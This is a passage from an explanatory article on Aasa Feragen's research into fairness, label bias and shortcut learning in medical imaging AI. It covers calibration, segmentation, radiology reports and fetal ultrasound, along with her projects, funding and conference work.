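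In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023), Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues share this concern but reject blindness as the solution. A network converts an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the prediction from that list. If nobody can infer the patient's group from the representation, representations have the same distribution in every group, and so do the predictions. The model must therefore call the same share of each group ill, which is called statistical parity.

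If 30 percent of one group and 10 percent of another have a disease, a perfect model would classify 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second as ill, so its predictions would reveal something about group membership. To reveal nothing about membership, a blind model has to classify the same share of both groups as ill, and the error rates of the two groups then add up to at least 20 percentage points.

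A weaker requirement is that representations match between the ill patients of both groups, and separately between the healthy ones. This allows the disease to be more common in one group, but it fails when severity differs. If most ill patients in one group have mild disease and most in the other have severe disease, the network has to represent mild and severe cases the same way. It can do so only by treating similar patients from different groups differently, which blindness was supposed to prevent.

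One could instead require that the prediction stay the same if the patient's sex alone changed. But sex affects body shape, organ size and how a disease appears, and it is unclear which of these should change with it.

Petersen and colleagues see possible advantages in a network that encodes group membership. It might learn the physical differences relevant to a diagnosis as matters of degree, which could suit nonbinary or mixed-race patients better than fixed categories, though they call this a highly idealised view. They accept that milder methods, which only discourage a network from encoding more about the group than it needs, may help. Invariant representations can also be useful when a new hospital has images but no labels. They object to strict blindness to group membership, and to treating the mere presence of demographic information as proof of unfairness. They recommend checking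 how well the model works in each group.

### Calibration and the size of groups

Such checks can mislead too. Many medical models give a risk instead of a yes or no, and doctors need to know whether a stated risk of 20 percent means 20 percent for every group. Calibration by groups is the condition

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r,

where Y = 1 means that the patient has or develops the disease, R is the model's risk score and G is the patient's group.

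Suppose a model gives 1,000 men and 10 women a risk of 20 percent, and this is each person's true risk. The model is then perfectly calibrated for both sexes, but the share of each group that falls ill will vary by chance. On average, that share will differ from 20 percent by about 1 percentage point among the men and by nearly 10 among the women. An auditor who treats this difference as the calibration error would typically find the model about ten times worse for women.

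Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, show that standard measures of calibration depend on group size. They combined two existing corrections into a measure that depended less on group size in their simulations. They also advise reporting a confidence interval for each group. In one case study, on reoffending among 4,652 young people in Catalonia, the intervals for small groups were too wide to support almost any conclusion about fairness. Test data therefore need enough people from each group, just as training data do.

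A model that gives every patient the average risk of their group is calibrated but can't tell patients within a group apart, so Petersen and colleagues ask for similar AUROC across groups as well as calibration. A model that meets both conditions can still distribute help unfairly. In their second case study, a model predicted depression from national registry data on more than 400,000 people. It was well calibrated overall, but its AUROC ranged from 0.6 to 0.75 between groups. People in the groups with low AUROC tended to get less extreme scores, so a health service that offered help only to those with the highest scores would select too few people from those groups.

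### Biased labels in breast cancer scans

All these measures depend on correct labels. If 10 percent of one group's labels are wrong at random, a model that is right about every patient will appear only 90 percent accurate in that group. Systematic label errors are more serious because the model can learn them, and those errors are then counted as correct in testing.

Feragen has studied this problem with Aditya Parikh and Sneha Das at DTU. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used MRI scans of 1,506 breast cancer patients. Each scan came with two tumour outlines, one approved by expert radiologists and one drawn by a program. The team measured agreement between outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas or volumes. A score of 1 means a perfect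 match. They trained models on equal numbers of patients from three age groups.

| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for testing | Dice score, age 40 or under | Dice score, age 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Program | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Program | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |
| Expert, same mix of easy and hard cases at each age | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
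| Expert, with program outlines for easy young cases | Expert | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Expert, with program outlines for easy older cases | Expert | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |

Testing the same model against the program's outlines made the age gap look 40 percent larger, which Parikh and colleagues call the "biased ruler" effect. Training on those outlines widened the true gap by 66 percent. This matters because many data sets use automatic outlines to save experts' time.

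Parikh and colleagues also conclude that younger patients' tumours are intrinsically harder to outline, since balancing easy and hard cases hardly changed the gap. The tumours of the youngest group were 66 percent larger on average and varied more in size. The evidence that label quality is not a cause is weaker. In the last two experiments in the table, the team swapped outlines only where the program's version was already good, so the labels changed little. Even so, the gap rose to 0.057 in one of these experiments, which seems inconsistent with their description of it as stable. They tested whether each gap differed from zero, but not whether the gaps differed from one another.

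Most hospitals have no second set of expert outlines to check against. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, therefore compare each outline with the confident predictions of a model not trained on that image. They count the points where the two disagree and record whether the outline is too wide or too narrow. If one group's outlines are consistently too wide, the labels may be biased. The model may also be systematically wrong, so the method can flag suspicious labels but cannot prove them incorrect.

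### Missing words in automatic radiology reports

Choosing a metric is even harder when a model writes text. Vision-language models can draft a radiology report from an X-ray, and researchers usually score the draft by its similarity to the radiologist's report. Most chest X-rays in the data sets are normal, so a model can score well by repeating stock sentences about normal findings.

In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on 60,000 examples, half from women and half from men. When the model always chose the most probable wording, it scored 0.78 on a common similarity scale, but only 0.3 to 0.5 percent of its reports were unique, compared with 82 percent of the radiologists' reports.

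To see which words were lost, the team measured how strongly each word w is associated with one sex,

s(w) = log(p_F(w) / p_M(w)),

where p_F(w) and p_M(w) are the word's shares of all words in women's and men's reports. A positive value means that the word is relatively more common in women's reports. They then compared the values for the model's reports with those for the radiologists'. Between 32 and 35 words with a clear association lost it, including "mastectomy", the surgical removal of a breast.

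Adding some randomness to the model's word choice made the reports more varied and reduced the number of such losses to between 3 and 17. But the similarity score fell to between 0.69 and 0.76, and 25 to 65 words became associated with one sex when they had not been in the radiologists' reports. "Pneumothorax", for instance, became linked to men. The word counts do not show whether any individual report was wrong, and clinicians have yet to confirm that the lost words matter for patients.

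Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) also criticised the usual scores. They built *SHOVIR*, a benchmark for shortcut learning in these models, because current evaluations rely on report-level metrics such as overlap in wording. Radiologists' reports are also an imperfect standard. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-examined X-rays from CheXpert and found that the original reports had left out an enlarged heart in up to 43.8 percent of cases. Metrics that compare a model's output with such reports, including the word measure that Feragen's group proposed, cannot detect an omission that the model shares with the radiologist.

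*RadRef* (2026) presents an alternative metric that scores a report against the image itself. In a test on 100 X-ray studies, the metric agreed with radiologists on whether the human-written or the generated report was better in 63 percent of cases, or 68.5 percent in its best configuration. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

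## Hospital projects, the Pioneer Centre, funding and public role

Researchers at the Copenhagen hospital Rigshospitalet, DTU and the University of Copenhagen have worked together on AI for fetal ultrasound since 2019. Feragen's main partners in this work are Martin Tolsgaard, a fetal medicine specialist at Rigshospitalet, Anders Nymark Christensen of DTU, and Mads Nielsen of DIKU, who had also worked with her on airway trees.

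During a scan, a sonographer moves a probe over the woman's abdomen until the screen shows a particular cross-section of the fetus, then freezes the image and measures it. A formula estimates the fetus's weight from the circumferences of its head and abdomen and the length of its thigh bone, so errors in the image or the measurements carry over into the estimate. According to Brixen, in *Artificial intelligence detects significantly more high-risk pregnancies*, current scans detect only half of all high-risk pregnancies.

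### Tools for fetal ultrasound

Some of the group's tools help sonographers get better images. Feragen led EXPLAIN-ME, a project on explainable AI that began in 2021 and also covered kidney tumours and robotic surgery. DTU Compute (2024) reported that by June 2024 the project had a model that selected good images as well as experienced clinicians. Jakob Ambsdorf, a doctoral student who spent time in the clinic at Rigshospitalet, found that sonographers wanted help with image quality more than with diagnosis. The tool therefore suggests small changes to the probe's position or the machine's settings, which Ambsdorf compared to lane assistance in a car. Feragen hoped the project would reduce differences in scan quality between hospitals.

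A related model assesses scans of the fetal heart. In *AI supported fetal echocardiography with quality assessment*, Taksoee-Vester, Mikolaj and colleagues trained and validated it on 5,363 images from 2,551 pregnancies at seven hospitals, then tested it on 100 patients from two hospitals.

In *Predicting abnormal fetal growth using deep learning*, Mikołaj, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 433,096 images from 65,752 patients to estimate fetal weight. Feragen, a coauthor, told Brixen that such a model can use all the information in an image, including tissue structures that people cannot see, whereas the usual method relies on three measurements.

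In September 2024 the four researchers formed a company, Prenaital, with Tanja Danner, its chief executive, to sell these tools. Feragen is its chief scientific officer, according to Femtech Insider's *Prenaital Secures $1.57M to Advance AI-Powered Prenatal Screening Technology* (2025). The BioInnovation Institute, a Danish foundation that supports new companies, gave Prenaital DKK 4 million at the start and DKK 10 million a year later.

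The company's main claim is that its models can detect up to 35 percent more high-risk pregnancies. If scans now find 50 of every 100, the models would find up to 67. But Brixen also writes that the growth model can detect up to 35 percent of all fetuses at risk of abnormal growth, which is a different quantity and may be a slip. Femtech Insider reports 30 percent more high-risk pregnancies. None of these figures comes with a false alarm rate, so they are hard to judge.

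Healthcare in Europe republished Brixen's article in May 2025 as *Using AI to better detect high-risk pregnancy*. Prenaital then expected to start selling the growth model in 2026. Its first product for checking image quality was awaiting regulatory approval, and researchers at Rigshospitalet were validating the technology on 200 pregnant women.

Two registered trials address recurring questions in Feragen's research. One, listed by Syfrah, compares DTU's fetal weight model with the standard formula and checks for bias by the mother's age and body mass index, the sex of the fetus and other factors. The other, listed by Veeva with Mary Ngo and Tolsgaard as contacts, has a planned enrolment of 150 participants. It compares expert sonographers with three other groups: one without AI support, one with AI support but no explanations, and one with AI support and detailed explanations.

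### Calipers as a shortcut

The group also found a clear case of shortcut learning in ultrasound. After freezing an image, sonographers usually type a label on it and place calipers, small markers at the ends of each measurement. Hospitals store the images with these markings, so the markings are very common in training data taken from stored images. But a model that highlights organs during a live scan has to work before anyone has added them.

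Researchers already knew that such markings could mislead models that classify images. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), Lin, Weng and colleagues, with Feragen as senior author, pointed out that the markings can also mislead segmentation models. Segmentation had seemed safer because a label on the screen may not show where an organ's edge runs, but a model can still learn to expect the label and fail to outline the organ when it is missing.

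The team trained a segmentation model on ultrasound images from the third trimester. The collection had 3,775 images, with 13 anatomical structures in four views, and the team kept 10 percent for testing. They tested the model on those images twice, first with the original markings and then after a program had replaced the markings with imitation tissue, a technique known as inpainting. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the doctor's outline, fell in all four views.

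| View | Dice score with markings | Dice score without markings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal head | 0.770 | 0.709 | 0.061 |
| Fetal abdomen | 0.821 | 0.789 | 0.032 |
| Fetal thigh bone | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.020 |
| Maternal cervix | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.045 |

Inpainting could have caused part of the loss, because the model had not been trained on edited images. A second test avoided this problem by using 110 screen recordings from one hospital. In each recording, the sonographer froze the image and then added the markings, so the first and last frames showed the same anatomy. A model that ignored the markings would draw the same outline in both. Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between the two outlines, again with the Dice score, and found that the outlines often differed.

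To fix this, they removed the markings from the images by inpainting and trained a new model on the cleaned versions. Its outlines were much more stable.

| View | Overlap between first and last frames, original model | Overlap, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fetal head | 0.891 | 0.984 |
| Fetal abdomen | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| Fetal thigh bone | 0.915 | 0.954 |
| Maternal cervix | 0.824 | 0.970 |

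These figures measure only consistency, so a model that drew the same wrong outline twice would score 1. The remedy removed most of the dependence on markings, but Lin and colleagues do not report how well the retrained model's outlines matched the doctors', so it is unclear how much accuracy the remedy restored. The improvement was largest for the cervix, which only ten of the recordings showed.

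The other shortcut in the paper comes from how many networks handle the edges of an image. These networks compute a value for each pixel from the pixels around it. At the edge, some of those neighbours don't exist, so the networks usually treat them as zeros, which is called zero padding. Suppose a network averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours, and every pixel in a row of skin has a brightness of 6. In the middle of the row the result is (6 + 6 + 6)/3 = 6, but at the left end it is (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4. This difference lets the network detect that a pixel is near the edge.

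This matters when the training images all have the object of interest in the middle, as photographs of skin lesions usually do. The network can then lower its loss by labelling everything near the edge as healthy skin. To test this, Lin and colleagues cut skin images into quarters and kept one quarter of each at random, so that many lesions touched the edge. A network trained on the original photographs performed worse the further a lesion lay from the centre, while one trained on the quarters worked across the whole image. Cropping training images at random is a simple remedy, but fewer than 15 percent of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 had done so.

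### TRUSTMIND and screening for depression

Feragen's other large hospital project, TRUSTMIND, concerns psychiatry. Melanie Ganz-Benjaminsen, who publishes as Melanie Ganz and regularly writes with Feragen about bias, leads it with DKK 20 million from the Lundbeck Foundation. The Neurobiology Research Unit at Rigshospitalet, where Ganz also works, describes it as a five-year project. The Lab for Neuroimaging and Neuroinformatics' *Trustmind* lists Feragen and Merete Osler, a professor at Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg Hospitals and the University of Copenhagen, as co-principal investigators. Sune Holm covers ethics and Katharina Ó Cathaoir covers law.

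According to TRUSTMIND's announcement of the grant, the team is developing algorithms that screen for major depressive disorder, using five data sets from Danish population registers and existing studies of patients. Patients in Denmark wait an average of 92 weeks to see a psychiatric specialist, and TRUSTMIND is meant to test whether AI can shorten the queue, as some people hope, by deciding who needs help most. The researchers will simulate the development of a screening tool to find out what goes wrong, but they do not intend to produce one ready for clinics, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Danish researchers develop algorithms for mental health*.

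TRUSTMIND's announcements contain no results from its own algorithms yet. The closest evidence comes from the research group's earlier depression model, which ranked some groups of patients less reliably than others. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The blind use of AI in healthcare can lead to invisible discrimination*, the researchers played the part of a start-up offering Danish municipalities a tool for allocating scarce treatment. Petersen and colleagues defined cases as all people aged 15 or over whom a doctor had diagnosed with depression in a given year between 2000 and 2018. They drew the comparison group from people without a diagnosis that year, so someone with unrecognised depression could be recorded as healthy.

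Feragen leads a separate project on this problem with Ganz. The Lab for Neuroimaging and Neuroinformatics project, *Measuring the reliability of trustworthy healthcare AI for mental health risk prediction*, starts from the premise that methods meant to make a model fairer can make it less fair when the diagnoses are biased. Suppose 100 people are depressed in each of two groups of 1,000, but doctors have diagnosed 90 of them in the first group and only 50 in the second. A model that identifies exactly the right 200 people will appear to raise 10 false alarms among the 910 undiagnosed people in the first group (1.1 percent) and 50 among the 950 in the second (5.3 percent). A developer who insisted on equal false positive rates might then make the model flag fewer people in the second group, which doctors already underdiagnose.

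Explanations can mislead for a similar reason. If men get fewer diagnoses, a model may use a patient's sex to predict diagnoses, and an explanation that ranks sex as important could be mistaken for a finding about the disease. The project will measure how different amounts of label bias affect explanation methods and look for ways to correct for it.

TRUSTMIND also helped fund *Responsible AI for mental health*, its invited workshop in Copenhagen on 5 and 6 October 2026, with speakers from psychiatry, machine learning and related fields.

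### The Pioneer Centre, grants and honours

The Pioneer Centre for AI carries out fundamental research and develops methods for addressing problems in society. DIKU hosts it, and DTU, the IT University of Copenhagen, Aalborg University and Aarhus University help lead it. It has seven research groups, called collaboratories, and Feragen leads the one on causality and explainability with Sebastian Weichwald and Ira Assent. The centre gives no start date for her role.

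The ultrasound study, which the centre helped fund, shows how the group's two subjects are related. The position of the calipers predicts where a model will find an organ, but the organ would be there without them. If an explanation only lists the cues the model used, a doctor can't tell from it whether those cues are related to the anatomy.

Feragen's largest projects share their budgets among several institutions, so the amounts below are not funding for her alone.

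| Project | Funder | Amount (DKK) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTMIND | Lundbeck Foundation | 20 million | Ganz |
| Deep Fetal Development | Novo Nordisk Foundation | 18,281,569 | Nielsen |
| EXPLAIN-ME | DIREC (Digital Research Centre Denmark) | 7.39 million | Feragen |
| Bias and Fairness in Medicine | Independent Research Fund Denmark | 2,699,194 | Feragen, Ganz and Holm |
| EurIPS conference | Carlsberg Foundation | 80,000 | Feragen |

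Feragen and Tolsgaard are participants in Deep Fetal Development, which has by far the most ultrasound data. The researchers plan to study all Danish pregnancies since 2009, with more than 20 million images of over 700,000 babies, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Deep Fetal Development*. They will link the images to health records, and for some families to genetic data, to predict disease in both mother and child. They also plan to test extra screening for high-risk women in 1,000 pregnancies.

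In 2024 Innovation Fund Denmark named Feragen one of that year's Innowomen, as DTU (2024) announced.

### Conferences and EurIPS

As a program chair of MIDL 2019, IPMI 2021 and MICCAI 2024, Feragen helped organise the review of submitted papers and decide which to accept. She also coedited the MICCAI 2024 proceedings.

In December 2025, Feragen co-chaired EurIPS, a new conference in Copenhagen. It let researchers present papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, without crossing the Atlantic to San Diego, where NeurIPS was taking place that week. According to Kokkegård (2025), in *AI researchers flock to Copenhagen*, the idea came from an online discussion that spring among European researchers who wanted to save travel costs and carbon emissions and to strengthen European innovation. The Carlsberg Foundation's *EurIPS* (2025), a summary of Feragen's grant,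 adds that travel restrictions and geopolitical tensions were keeping many researchers away from San Diego.

Feragen and Søren Hauberg got approval for the conference from NeurIPS in the summer, and NeurIPS (2025) announced its support on 16 July. The organisers had less than five months to prepare, and the conference sold out. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, put attendance at about 2,200. Hauberg had expected perhaps four workshops, but there were 18, with almost 600 posters.

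Hauberg argued publicly that Europe would fall behind if researchers and investors met mainly in the United States. Feragen's published comments are about the research community. She told DTU Compute (2025) that many researchers were looking for somewhere in Europe to meet, that the existing options soon get chaotic, and that a summit was probably the best format for now. A panel on the last day discussed whether to repeat EurIPS or start an independent European conference, but reached no firm conclusion.

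### Technical specialists in public debate

Feragen set out her view of the researcher's public role in her inaugural lecture at DTU in January 2023. Social scientists, activists and politicians were already debating AI systems that had failed outside the laboratory, relied on shortcuts, or produced racist and sexist results. In the lecture's abstract, published by DTU Compute, Feragen addressed technical colleagues directly and argued that it "would be a mistake" to leave this debate to others, which technical specialists find easy to do because much of it is ethical and political.

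She gave three reasons. Transparency about how tools work and where they fail can better inform public debate, which may lead to better political decisions about AI. Developers who understand the objections can build systems that are easier to put into practice. Responsible AI also poses interesting unsolved technical problems.

The caliper study, published a year later, supports her case. It took people who understood both the network and how hospitals store images to notice that the model would fail in live scans. The first reason is less certain, because it depends on tools that describe a model's limits correctly. Feragen began her own project on depression out of concern that current fairness and explanation methods may not describe those limits correctly.

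She has also written for a Danish audience with Ganz and Holm. The Lab for Neuroimaging and Neuroinformatics lists two of their articles, whose titles translate as "Algorithms copy doctors' prejudices about race and sex" and "Can artificial intelligence give fair predictions?" When the University of Copenhagen publicised the depression study, Ganz and Holm gave the warnings to politicians. Holm suggested that health services might need evidence of a benefit to patients before they invest in an algorithm. Feragen coauthored the study but made no statement in the university's article.

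### FUTURE-AI and regulation

Feragen is also a co-author of *FUTURE-AI*, an international guideline on medical AI (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023). *FUTURE-AI* sets out 30 practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. A group of 117 experts from 50 countries commented and voted on successive drafts over two years. By the end, no more than 5 percent of members opposed any one recommendation. The *BMJ* published the guideline in 2025.

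Her part in the framework was limited. Fifteen other members devised it and wrote the first recommendations. Like all the coauthors, she answered the surveys, gave feedback and approved the text. Her name comes second only because the paper lists most authors alphabetically by first name.

Many of the guideline's practices, such as testing a model at several hospitals, reporting results by group, and checking that explanations do not point to shortcuts, match Feragen's research. Some of its examples fit less well. The guideline mentions "bias-free representation" and adjusting a model to equalise its error rates as ways to improve fairness, and it gives statistical parity as a possible measure. In the same year, Feragen and her coauthors argued against strict blindness to group membership and the statistical parity it produces. Lekadir and colleagues leave the choice of technique to developers,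 so she could endorse the practices without endorsing every example.

In the guideline, Lekadir and colleagues also write that current regulations prevent developers from changing a medical model after its release, because a change would invalidate the original approval tests. They want future regulations to let hospitals adapt a model within limits agreed in advance. They leave open who should carry out audits and who should be accountable for a model's errors.

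*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) applies several of these practices to sonographers, including regular audits and a log of the model's predictions and the clinical decisions that follow. In 2025 Feragen and ten coauthors, including Taksøe-Vester and Bashir, reviewed AI in fetal ultrasound for Danish doctors in *Kunstig intelligens og føtalmedicinsk ultralydskanning*. They expected AI to improve training and make diagnosis more uniform, but wrote that its limitations and the regulatory challenges still had to be addressed.
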